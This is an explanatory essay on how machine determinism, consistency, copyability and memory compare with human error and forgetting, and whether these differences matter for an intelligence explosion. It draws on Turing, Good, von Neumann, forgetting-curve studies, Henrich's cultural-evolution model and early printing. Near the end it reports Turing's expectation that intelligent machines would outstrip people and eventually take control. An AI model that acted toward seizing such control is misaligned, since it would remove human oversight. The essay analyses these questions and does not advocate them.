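# Reproducibility and memory in humans and machines, and the conditions for an intelligence explosion

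## What reproducibility, memory and an intelligence explosion mean

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI, so that progress keeps accelerating. Mathematicians and computer scientists were discussing the possibility in the 1960s, and some of the discussion starts from how computers differ from people. A digital computer repeats an operation exactly, keeps what it stores, and copies its contents to another computer without loss, whereas people make mistakes, forget, and cannot be copied. Some writers have inferred from these differences that machine intelligence will overtake human intelligence, and a few have drawn conclusions about when or how quickly this will happen.

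The inference needs checking at two points. First, the computers of the 1950s and 1960s followed programs that people wrote instruction by instruction, whereas the leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that learn from data and may not be as exact. Second, even where people and machines do differ, the difference may have little to do with an intelligence explosion. For example, a tape recorder stores speech far more exactly than any person can remember it, but it cannot design a better tape recorder.

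### The classical machine

A classical machine is a digital computer that stores discrete symbols and runs a program step by step on reliable components. Turing (1950) described its three parts in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. A store holds both the data and the table of instructions, an executive unit performs single operations such as multiplication, and a control makes sure the machine follows the instructions in the right order. In Turing's example, one instruction adds the number in storage position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and puts the sum back in 4302.

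In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good contrasted a machine of "classical" design with an "ultraparallel" one, in which a great many elements work at once, as neurons do in a brain. Philosophers use "classical" more loosely. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, it covers Turing-style computation in general, including versions with parallel processors or random steps.

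Turing classed digital computers among the machines that jump from one definite state to another, with states different enough that the risk of confusing them can be ignored. He added that, strictly speaking, there are no such machines: "Everything really moves continuously." A light switch passes through every position between off and on, but we ignore those positions for convenience. So engineers impose discreteness on a continuous world, and the way they do it explains why computers store information so well.

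A picture can be sent down a wire as a voltage, with 0 volts for black, 1 volt for white and the greys in between. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* follows such a signal through a chain of circuits, each of which should copy or invert it exactly. Every real circuit adds a small error. A slightly wrong voltage is also a valid voltage for a slightly different picture, so no later circuit can detect the error, and the errors accumulate. If each copy loses 0.1 volts, a white dot that starts at 1 volt falls to 0.9 after one copy and to 0.5, a mid-grey, after five.

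A digital circuit treats every incoming voltage as either a 0 or a 1. If 0.9 volts arrives, the circuit treats it as a 1 and sends out 1.0 volts. The next wire may lose another tenth of a volt, but the next circuit restores it, so the thousandth copy is as good as the first. Lawlor's *Digital vs. Analog Circuits* gives a similar example of counting on fingers, where a little finger raised a quarter of the way still counts as zero, so the hand can wobble without changing the number.

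Engineers leave a forbidden zone between the voltages that count as 0 and those that count as 1, and they hold outputs to a stricter standard than inputs. The gap between the two standards lets a signal pick up some noise on the way and still be read correctly. However, a wire that could have carried any shade of grey now carries only one of two values, so 256 shades take eight binary digits (bits). Restoring the signal also takes energy, so each stage needs active components, according to the lecture slides for MIT's *The Digital Abstraction* (2023). A disturbance big enough to push a 1 into the range for 0 still causes an error, and every later circuit will copy it because the result can't be distinguished from a correct 0.

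Good called this kind of restoration "regeneration" and saw it in human speech too. A listener tends to remember a word but not its exact sound, which leaves less to store. People therefore have some digital storage in language, and above all in writing, even if their brains lose much of what they take in.

### Determinism, consistency and copyability

"Reproducibility" is an umbrella term for three properties that are easy to run together.

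A system is deterministic if the same input always gives exactly the same output. A pocket calculator, for example, shows 56 every time it is given 7 × 8. Turing's discrete-state machines have this property because the present state and the input together determine the next state, and because small physical disturbances do not grow into large ones, as they can in the weather or on an avalanche slope. But Turing also described a digital computer "with a random element", whose instructions include the equivalent of throwing a die, so even a digital computer is deterministic only if it is designed to be.

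Consistency means that a system succeeds on every attempt at a task it can do, even if the wording or route differs. A skilled baker makes good bread every morning without repeating the same movements. Copyability means that what a system has learned can be duplicated exactly on other hardware. A baker's written recipe can be copied in a second, but each apprentice has to develop their own feel for dough.

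A system can have some of these properties without the others. A program with a wrong figure in its tax table is deterministic and can be copied perfectly, but it returns the same wrong bill every time. The baker is consistent but neither deterministic nor copyable. Adding random choices to a program makes it nondeterministic but no harder to copy.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines consistency a little differently for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks of many steps. The researchers ran agents on the same task several times and scored "outcome consistency" as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0. This makes sense for a business deciding what to hand over to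 an agent, since it can plan around predictable failure. But a machine that always fails to design a better machine contributes nothing to an intelligence explosion, so the definition of consistency above requires success. That definition also covers changes of wording, such as "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", which the paper measures separately as robustness.

Their results give a first reason to treat consistency and ability separately. Across 15 models released over about two years and tested on two sets of tasks, gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Stronger models have come out since, so the size of the gap may have changed. The distinction doesn't depend on that size, because a highly capable system can still be erratic and a limited one can be very dependable within its range.

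### Retention and recall

Memory also has two parts. Retention is keeping information unchanged, and recall is finding the right piece when it is needed. Recall can fail even when the information has been retained. The psychologist Koriat (2000) gives the example of an acquaintance's name that someone cannot remember now but remembers later or immediately recognizes in a list.

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, showed how large the gap can be between what people retain and what they can recall. They played recorded lists of words to 929 high-school students in and around Toronto. Each word or group of words followed the name of its category, for example "weapons" before "bomb, cannon". Afterwards, half the students in each class wrote down the words they remembered on a blank sheet, and the other half did so on a sheet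 with the category names printed on it. On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, the printed names raised recall from roughly 16 words to 36, an increase of 19.8 words, or 126%. Both groups had heard the same recording under the same conditions, so the students with blank sheets must have retained many words they could not recall. Guessing from the category names explains little of the difference, since people asked to name members of a category give any particular word on the lists only about 6% or 7% of the time.

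A classical machine has nearly perfect retention, and perfect recall of a limited kind. It can always fetch the contents of a storage position if it is given the position's number. But when it is asked for stored information relevant to a new problem, it can only do what somebody has programmed it to do, so people can lose documents on their own hard disks. I. J. Good thought that recall, rather than retention, was the remarkable part of human memory.

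### A language model and the machine underneath it

A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights hold what the network has learned. During training, a learning algorithm compares the network's output with the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly so that the next output comes closer. A language model is a neural network that is first trained to predict text, one word or piece of a word at a time.

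A trained model takes in text and uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next piece. The surrounding software picks one piece, adds it to the text and feeds the whole back in, repeating this until the answer is complete. The weights normally don't change during this process, so anything the model takes from the conversation has to be in the context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The weights are like what a doctor learned at medical school, and the context window is like the patient's file open on the desk. Once the conversation is no longer in the context window, the model retains nothing from it, whereas a real doctor would remember something of the patient and treat the next one a little better for it. Lasting learning from experience during use, without losing what was learned before, is called continual learning.

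The neural networks discussed here run on classical machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that neural networks and classical computation are compatible, since a digital computer can carry out a network's arithmetic. The weights are ordinary digital data, so the machine retains them exactly, and anyone who has the file can make an identical copy of the model.

The other properties do not carry over automatically. Most services choose each next piece of text partly at random, in proportion to the computed probabilities, which makes the model a case of Turing's computer with a random element. The output can vary even when the software always takes the most probable piece. In a post quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of this variation to the changing load on the servers, which alters how many requests the hardware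 processes together. The machine can also carry out every multiplication correctly and still produce a false statement, because the weights encode something false or because the model did not retrieve the right fact.

That last failure is common. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text that originally preceded it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in either direction, such as "Which club hosted the first concert by the band Oasis?" and "Which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk?" Leading models of the time, including GPT-5, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer straight away, even though digital storage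 preserves their weights perfectly. Letting a model write out intermediate reasoning first recovered 40–65% of the facts that it had stored but could not directly produce. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of the tongue.

### The intelligence explosion

Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine "could design even better machines; there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". This argument depends only on the machine's ability and has no premise about exact repetition, storage or copying, so anyone who thinks those matter has to explain what role they play.

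It also doesn't settle the pace of improvement. A machine that can design a better one might need longer for each improvement as the easy ideas run out. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, treat the explosion as a feedback loop that makes AI progress very fast. They consider any threshold for "very fast" fairly arbitrary and don't set one. They would even apply the term to a single large jump in pace with no further acceleration. The definition at the head of this section is stricter because it requires progress to keep accelerating, which happens only if each gain speeds up progress more than the growing difficulty of the next gain slows it down.

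Davidson and colleagues distinguish loops by what the AI improves: its own software, the design of chips, or the production of chips. New software is the quickest to put into use, and new chip factories are the slowest, taking years. A software intelligence explosion is driven by better software alone, with computing hardware and human researchers held fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this case once AI systems have taken over all AI research. This case is useful for comparing people with machines because neither new factories nor extra staff can account for the result.

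### Four ways a difference can bear on an explosion

A property that distinguishes machines from people may be necessary for an intelligence explosion, meaning that none could happen without it. This is a strong claim, because a single plausible route to an explosion among machines that lack the property is enough to defeat it.

A difference between humans and machines is sufficient if it would cause an intelligence explosion by itself. Computers have been deterministic, copyable and able to retain data exactly since Turing's day, yet decades passed without an explosion. Those properties are therefore not sufficient, even together. At the least, the machines must also be able to do AI research.

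A difference between humans and machines may affect only when AI becomes able to take over the research, or how fast progress runs from then on. A property can affect one of these without affecting the other. Inconsistent agents could delay the handover for years, because people would have to keep checking their work. Being easy to copy might do little to bring the handover closer but speed up progress a great deal afterwards. Davidson and colleagues note that more computing power lets the same software run more times in parallel, which for automated research is like having more researchers.

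Or the difference may be real but irrelevant. If two runs of an AI researcher find the same improvement in different ways and describe it in different words, the next system gains as much from either, so exact repetition would add nothing.

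## How much people err and forget, and how groups make up for it

Researchers have measured how quickly people forget and how often they contradict themselves. Most of these measurements describe one person working alone, but people develop technology in groups. A group can preserve and even improve a skill although every member copies it imperfectly. The individual measurements therefore matter less for an intelligence explosion than they first seem to.

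### How quickly one person forgets

In 1879 and 1880 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized thousands of nonsense syllables to measure how fast he forgot them. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) repeated the experiment with Dros as the only subject. Each list had eight rows of 13 syllables. Dros went over each row, speaking softly at a fixed speed, until he could recite it once from memory without a mistake. He relearned each list between 20 minutes and 31 days later. The main experiment took about 70 hours.

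Ebbinghaus measured memory by "savings", the share of the original work a person avoids when relearning. If a row takes 25 repetitions to learn and 20 to relearn a day later, the savings are 5/25, or 20%. Dros needed about 31 repetitions to learn a row and 16 to relearn it 20 minutes later, for savings of 47%. After 31 days he needed 28 repetitions where he had first needed 29, so almost all the benefit had gone.

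| Delay | Savings, Ebbinghaus | Savings, Dros |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 minutes | 58% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 37% |
| 9 hours | 36% | 28% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% |
| 2 days | 28% | 23% |
| 6 days | 25% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 4% |

Both men lost more in the first 20 minutes than in the rest of the month. Their curves look alike except at 31 days, where Dros's result is probably the unusual one. The two subjects of an earlier German replication still saved 26% and 20% after that interval. Dros had learned all his 31-day lists near the start of the experiment, when learning took him less time. Correcting for this raises his 31-day figure to about 14%.

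Savings can reveal information that a person has retained but can't recall. Someone who can't recite a single syllable of a row may still relearn it faster than a new one. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, proved that the measure does not depend on how well the person first learned the material. It fails for very easy material, because a person who needs only one reading both times scores 100%, even after forgetting everything in between.

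Nonsense syllables are close to the worst case for human memory, because they have no meaning to connect with anything the learner already knows. The forgetting curve shows how poorly people retain arbitrary data, but it doesn't show how much of their working knowledge an engineer loses in a month.

### Judging the same task twice

People asked the same question a month apart often give different answers, and may not notice because they have forgotten the first. Grimstad and Jørgensen, in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, tested this with seven experienced software consultants. In three sessions about a month apart, the consultants read descriptions of small programming jobs and estimated how many hours they would need for each. Six of the jobs appeared twice, hidden among 48 others.

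To compare two estimates, Grimstad and Jørgensen divided the larger by the smaller and subtracted one, so 10 hours followed by 15 counts as a difference of 50%. Over the 42 pairs, the mean difference was 71% and the median 50%. One consultant estimated the same job at 8 hours and then at 25, and another job at 80 hours and then at 30. Each of the seven consultants had at least one pair of estimates that differed by a factor of two or more. The first and second estimates still had a correlation of 0.7, so the consultants could mostly tell big jobs from small ones.

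The consultants were not deterministic, and they were not consistent either, since estimates of 8 hours and 25 hours can't both be close to the truth. But the study has only seven subjects, and a programmer who misjudges how long a job will take may still write working code every time.

Errors like these partly cancel out. When Grimstad and Jørgensen added up each consultant's six estimates, the typical difference between the first total and the second fell to 36%. Averaging the estimates of four people also halves the random error, if their errors are independent and of similar size. It doesn't reduce an error they all share, such as optimism about deadlines, but colleagues who discuss a job can remind one another of work that each had overlooked.

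Checking works in a similar way. If three reviewers each miss one bug in ten, independently of each other, together they will miss only one in a thousand. Real reviewers do worse than this because they often have similar training and overlook similar things, but a team can still be much more reliable than any of its members.

### How much a brain holds and how fast it can act

People may forget partly because their brains have little room to store memories. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how much information one synapse can store. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron signals to another, and experience changes its strength. Larger synapses are stronger, so the researchers measured synapse sizes in electron-microscope images of the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories.

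Researchers looked for places where the same sending fibre touched the same receiving branch twice. Both synapses in such a pair have had the same history of signals, so any difference in size shows how imprecisely the brain sets their strength. Sizes within a pair typically varied by only about 8%, while sizes across the tissue differed by a factor of 60. About 26 distinguishable sizes fit into that range, and choosing one of them takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits.

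Here "distinguishable" means that an ideal observer could tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. Raising the threshold to 76% still gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits, so the estimate depends little on the threshold. The small sample of about 20 pairs, all from rats, is a bigger weakness.

A single signal across a synapse is unreliable because the synapse often fails to release its chemical transmitter. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many signals a synapse would have to average to reach the precision they observed. If it releases transmitter one time in ten, it needs about 1,300 signals, which takes 22 minutes at one per second. The brain apparently gets its precision by averaging over time, whereas a digital circuit immediately restores every signal to a 0 or a 1.

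A human brain with around 100 trillion synapses storing 4.7 bits each would hold about 59 terabytes. (Each weight in a language model also stores only a few bits.) However, *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that such counts are upper limits. Only an observer who could read every synapse directly could recover that much, while a brain has to retrieve its memories through the firing of neurons.

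People act on information much more slowly than these capacities might suggest. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister surveyed activities as different as typing, perception and feats of memory, and estimated a typical rate of about 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. A very fast typist might type ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, which gives 10 bits per second. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, bases an argument about machine copies on a similarly low estimate of how much information a sentence conveys.

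The rate of ten bits per second excludes how hard a typist presses each key, because that doesn't change the text, yet the brain has to control the force of every finger while keeping the typist upright in the chair. The rate is therefore closer to a limit on how quickly a person's choices can steer a result than to a limit on what the brain processes, and even that depends on how the researcher defines the task. It also doesn't measure how valuable each choice is. A scientist who picks the better of two research programmes supplies one bit, which may be more valuable than a year of typing.

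Ten bits per second for 16 waking hours a day adds up to about 2 gigabytes over 80 years, tens of thousands of times less than 59 terabytes. Some of that gap must come from the generous way of counting storage, and the rest probably comes from things people learn that the rate omits, such as how to see and walk. Either way, it seems unlikely that people forget mainly because their brains are full.

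The low rate limits how much one person can learn from others. Better equipment might not help. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that a brain implant with a huge number of channels might let people communicate about as fast as they do by phone. So people divide knowledge among specialists, and an idea that needs two distant specialties may have to wait until one person learns both or specialists from each meet.

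### When forgetting helps

Forgetting may also be useful. The neuroscientists Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argued in 2017 that memory exists to support good decisions, and that forgetting helps by removing outdated information and details that would get in the way of generalizing. For example, if a brown dog bites someone on a rainy Tuesday, the useful lesson is how the dog behaved before it bit. A person who gave every detail equal weight might also treat the weather and the day of the week as signs of danger.

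Statisticians call this problem overfitting. A curve that passes through every measurement also fits the random errors, so it predicts new measurements worse than a smoother curve would. Engineers guard against overfitting in neural networks too, for example by penalizing large weights during training.

But the argument is about which memories should influence a decision, and a machine can keep information without letting it influence the decision. It can store every measurement, fit a smooth curve to them, and fit a different curve next year when somebody has a better idea of what matters. A brain that has lost the details can't refit the curve. Human forgetting is also not selective enough to be a well-designed filter, since people forget names and experimental results they badly want to remember.

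So perfect retention is a smaller advantage than it looks. It preserves the raw material for learning, but the learner still has to work out what to generalize from it, which is the difficult part.

### How a group can improve a skill by copying it badly

Groups also forget, but over a longer time. Everyone who can make a good fishing net eventually dies, so the skill lasts only if other people learn it, and they learn it imperfectly. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, worked out when such a skill improves over generations and when it decays.

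Suppose N people differ in skill, and everyone in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners end up worse than the person they copy. Henrich writes α (alpha) for the gap between that person's skill and the most common result among the learners. The results also vary, because people make different mistakes and try different things, and he writes β (beta) for the size of this spread. A few learners do better than the person they copied, through luck or a successful experiment.

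Henrich describes the learners' results with a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. His main result follows from two properties of this distribution. The mean is 0.577β above the most common value, and the best of N results is, on average, β ln N above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Call the average skill today z.

1. The best of the N people has a skill of about z + β ln N.
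2. The next generation copies that person, and its most common result is lower by α, at z + β ln N − α.
3. Its average result is 0.577β higher than its most common one, at z + β ln N − α + 0.577β.

Subtracting today's average, z, gives the change in one generation:

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Copying loss pulls the average down. A larger population pulls it up, because the best of many learners is likely to be further above the average than the best of a few. The skill improves if the change is positive, which requires

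N > exp(α/β − 0.577).

If α is 7 times β, the group needs about 616 people to keep the skill from decaying. If α is only 3.5 times β, 19 people are enough. The difference is this large because the required group size grows exponentially with the ratio of α to β.

Variation in copying helps in this model because a larger β speeds up improvement and lowers the threshold. If everyone copied perfectly, α and β would both be zero, and the skill would neither decay nor improve.

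Henrich was writing about human learners, but his formula suggests what exact copying could add. Suppose a group can copy its best version without loss and keeps experimenting, so that α is zero but β is not. The threshold then falls to exp(−0.577), or 0.56, so even a single learner would make progress on average. More learners would still help, but with diminishing returns, since doubling their number adds only 0.69β per generation. The model also assumes that someone can recognize which version is best.

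### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and barbed spears.

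Archaeological finds suggest that the Tasmanians lost some technologies and never developed others. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and 15 for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record soon after that. Fish bones also disappear by about 3,800 years ago, although Henrich mentions that another archaeologist suggested the earlier ones came from the stomachs of seals.

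In Henrich's account, isolation left too few people to learn from. He starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians when Europeans arrived. Without children, and assuming that men and women practised different crafts, that leaves roughly 800–1,000 learners for any one skill. A hard skill with α/β = 8 has a threshold of 1,674 people, so a pool of 4,000 would improve it while a pool of 1,000 would slowly lose it. Both pools would improve an easier skill with α/β = 5. The model predicts that an isolated group loses its hardest skills and goes on refining its easy ones, and Tasmanian stone tools did become somewhat finer.

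Henrich argues against the explanation that the Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed in their climate. He compares them with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived in an even colder maritime climate on much the same food but had bows, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians, and they stayed in contact with larger populations to the north.

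In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject both the model and the history. They argue that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents rather than from the best practitioner available. In simulations where learners copied only their parents, or copied whatever most people did, larger populations were no more skilled. A shrinking group could also compensate by practising more, or accept slightly worse nets.

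Their archaeological objection is more damaging. Bone points are the only type of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. According to Vaesen and colleagues, the Tasmanians afterwards went on making things that were harder to make, such as woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes. If so, the difficulty of copying bone points cannot explain why the Tasmanians stopped making them.

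Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that Henrich's original paper had already dealt with learning from parents. If learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the change in average skill is p times what it was in the original model. Progress or decay is slower, but the threshold stays the same. This answers the simulations in which nobody ever copies the best person. But when p is zero the formula gives no change, so it must treat learning from parents as free of loss on average, which seems generous. If children also lost some skill in copying their parents, a group would presumably need more people to make up for it. The reply leaves the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, so the bone points remain a problem.

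Tests in other societies have given mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation, only two of which supported an effect of population. According to surveys summarized in *Expanding the causal menu*, the risk of running short of food predicts the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools better than population size does. Population does seem to matter among farmers and herders. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) studied 40 such groups and found that the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) ran the models with a different definition of complexity and showed that the answer can also depend on the definition.

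Henrich and colleagues object that many of the negative studies measured the wrong population. The model depends on how many people exchange knowledge, and a small band that regularly meets its neighbours is part of a much larger pool. They also cite laboratory experiments in which larger or better-connected groups built up more skill at unfamiliar tasks.

The laboratory evidence makes the mechanism credible, but the case that it explains Tasmania is weak. The thresholds aren't estimates of real population sizes, because Henrich had no measurements of α or β for any actual tool. It is reasonable to apply to machines the more general point that lossy copying doesn't rule out steady improvement, provided that learners vary and can pick out good examples to follow.

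### What cheap exact copies did for cities

Writing lets people pass on knowledge without relying on memory, and printing made written copies cheap and nearly identical. Johannes Gutenberg set up the first press with movable type in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, used the spread of presses to test whether printing had affected economic growth. There are few income records for individual cities from that time, so he used population as a sign of prosperity.

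Cities that had a printing press by 1500 grew 60% faster over the following century than otherwise similar cities. In one of Dittmar's regressions, which controls for size, ports, universities and other influences, a press made a city about 21% larger by 1600 than it would otherwise have been. The same cities had no clear growth advantage between 1400 and 1500.

Printers might have chosen cities with good prospects. To account for this, Dittmar used the spread of printing outwards from Mainz, where only a few people knew how it worked at first. Cities closer to Mainz were more likely to get a press early, but they had not been growing faster before printing arrived. When he compared cities using only the differences in adoption that distance could explain, he still found a large effect.

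The benefit went mostly to ports, and in other cities the effect was modest and statistically insignificant. Dittmar attributes this to printed manuals that taught merchants arithmetic, bookkeeping and how to calculate interest, skills that were most valuable in long-distance trade.

Exact copies of a text did not pass on all of the skill behind it. Knowledge of how to cast movable type stayed within the trade for nearly a century, and the earliest known published description dates from 1540. Industrial techniques in general spread mainly when skilled workers moved. Printing cities also gained some of their advantage because scholars, merchants and craftsmen met in the printers' workshops.

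Printing also did not set off accelerating growth in these cities. Their estimated lead in population was about 21% after one century, 30% after two and 35% after three, so most of it came early. Part of the slowdown may be due to other cities getting presses. Population is also an indirect measure of economic growth, and economists looking at national productivity or income per head have found no effect of printing. Still, Dittmar's results suggest that cheap, exact copying can greatly help people who can use what they read, even while their own memories stay as unreliable as before.

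### Which comparison is fair

A computer remembers far better than an unaided person. After a month, Dros had forgotten almost all of a list of syllables that a disk would have kept in full. But nobody needs a person to store such lists, because a literate society keeps its records outside its members' heads, now mostly on the same kind of hardware that runs AI systems. Language models, in turn, learned mostly from text that people wrote. Since both people and AI systems can use these records, access to them can't explain much of the difference between the two.

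For an intelligence explosion, the fair comparison is between AI systems and the whole community of human researchers, including their papers, their computers and their checks on one another's work. Individual limits still matter in that community when one person has to do the thinking. For example, someone has to know two ideas to combine them, even if both are already in the library, and a person who could combine them may never have time to read about both.

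Training each new researcher also takes years. In Henrich's terms, writing brings the copying loss α close to zero for the knowledge people put into words, but α stays high for everything else an expert knows. Copying the weights of a trained neural network brings α to zero for the skill itself.

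## Turing and Good on reliable machines, 1947 to 1965

Alan Turing and I. J. Good both expected machines to become more intelligent than people. Both knew that computers calculate and store information more exactly than people do, but neither based his prediction on this. Turing thought an intelligent machine would have to make mistakes, and Good proposed one that would forget.

### Why an infallible machine cannot be intelligent

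In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Turing (1947) told the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), a computer he was designing. According to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*, this was the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. The first stored-program electronic computer did not run until June 1948.

Turing discussed a mathematical argument against intelligent machines. For some logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable. A machine that never gives a wrong answer must therefore sometimes give no answer. According to the argument, a human mathematician would look for new methods and eventually determine whether any given formula is provable.

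Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine, suggesting that it could occasionally give a wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and their colleagues let them try again. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", but the theorems don't rule out intelligence in a machine that makes mistakes. Similarly, a student who guesses on an exam when unsure will get more questions right than one who leaves them blank, but will also get some wrong.

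The argument is about wrong answers and gives no reason to want unreliable hardware. Turing wanted programs for the ACE to keep checking that certain equations held, and to stop the machine if an equation did not hold. He also saw a practical benefit in exact storage. Once somebody has written the instructions for a common procedure, every later program can use them, and programmers can forget how the procedure works.

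### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

In the 1950 paper, Turing named the two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave differently from its design. An error of conclusion is a false statement in the machine's output, which can occur without any fault; a machine in perfect working order could repeatedly type "0 = 1". A machine that generalizes from examples will also reach some false conclusions, like the English children in Turing's example who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly.

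Exact repetition and storage protect only against errors of functioning. The false statements of language models are mostly errors of conclusion.

Turing expected learning machines to be fallible. He wrote that learned processes can't produce completely certain results, because a machine could not unlearn a process that did. This doesn't quite follow, because a neural network can give the same learned response every time while its weights stay fixed, and a different response after further training. But Turing was right that learning from examples leads to errors of conclusion.

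Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, went further. He believed that mathematicians inevitably make mistakes because they are able to hit on entirely new methods, and he pointed out that the most reliable people seldom find such methods. This is thin evidence, and the link may be weaker for machines, because a program can generate wild conjectures and keep only those that pass a reliable check. Turing mentioned in the talk that a machine could test whether a formal proof is valid. Such a test would keep many errors made during the search out of the result.

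### Indexed memories and random choices

Most of the 1951 talk describes how a machine might learn from experience. Turing proposed a simple memory that listed, in chronological order, every statement the machine had heard or made and every move it had played in games such as chess and Go. He added "indexes of experiences", one of which might give the times at which each word had occurred, and another might list patterns of pieces on the Go board.

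To make a choice, the machine would look up features of its present situation in the indexes, find what it had done in similar situations, and see how well that had turned out. If the precedents conflicted, it could at first follow the majority. Later it might also record its internal states and devise new indexes.

A digital computer can easily keep the list. The indexes are harder, because a Go player who remembers every past game still has to see which old position resembles the present one in the ways that matter. So Turing assumes that the machine can retain the list, and his design depends on whether it can recall the relevant entries.

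Turing also wanted some of the machine's choices to follow a tape of random digits. In 1950 he had explained that a systematic search can get stuck in a long stretch without solutions, which random guesses avoid. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The systematic method is faster for this problem, because the only solution is 81, which a machine counting up from 51 reaches on its 31st try, while random guesses would take about 150 tries on average. Random search does better when there are many solutions, and Turing thought learning was such a problem, since many ways of behaving would satisfy a teacher.

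Turing was therefore willing to give up some determinism, but he still relied on exact storage for teaching. A mechanic who suspected a fault could return the machine to an earlier state, which is impossible with a child, and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there.

At the end of the talk, Turing assumed such machines existed and considered what would follow. He thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". He said people should expect them to take control at some stage.

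Not dying would give machines an advantage in retention, because they could keep building on what they already knew, while each human generation has to relearn its skills, with some loss. People also sharpen their wits through conversation, so conversation alone does not set machines apart. Neither point explains how machines would come to think, so both bear on the pace of progress after that. Turing did not estimate that pace or argue for it beyond these remarks.

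### How to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts

A brain works well even though its neurons are unreliable, which suggests that a system can be more reliable than its components. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build such a system in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, which he gave as lectures in 1952 and published in 1956.

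His simplest method feeds the same input to three identical machines and takes the majority answer. Suppose each machine is wrong with probability p, independently of the others.

1. Exactly two machines are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), since any one of the three could be the one that is right.
2. All three are wrong with probability p³.
3. The majority is wrong in both cases, so its error rate is 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

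If p is 1%, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, or once in roughly 3,400 answers instead of once in 100.

This assumes that the component counting the votes never fails. If it fails with probability ε, the error rate becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³). With ε and p both at 1%, the error rate is 1.03%, slightly worse than that of a single machine.

Voting is still useful in a long computation, where errors would otherwise build up from step to step. Von Neumann showed that when ε is below one in six, repeated votes bring the error rate towards a stable level a little above ε. When ε is one in six or more, the error rate drifts towards 50%, where the output is no better than a coin toss. His proof for circuits in general needed a stricter limit of 0.73%, though he noted that a more elaborate construction could relax it.

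With this method, each further step in the computation triples the number of components. For 160 steps the machine would need 3¹⁶⁰ components, more than von Neumann's figure for the number of electrons in the universe.

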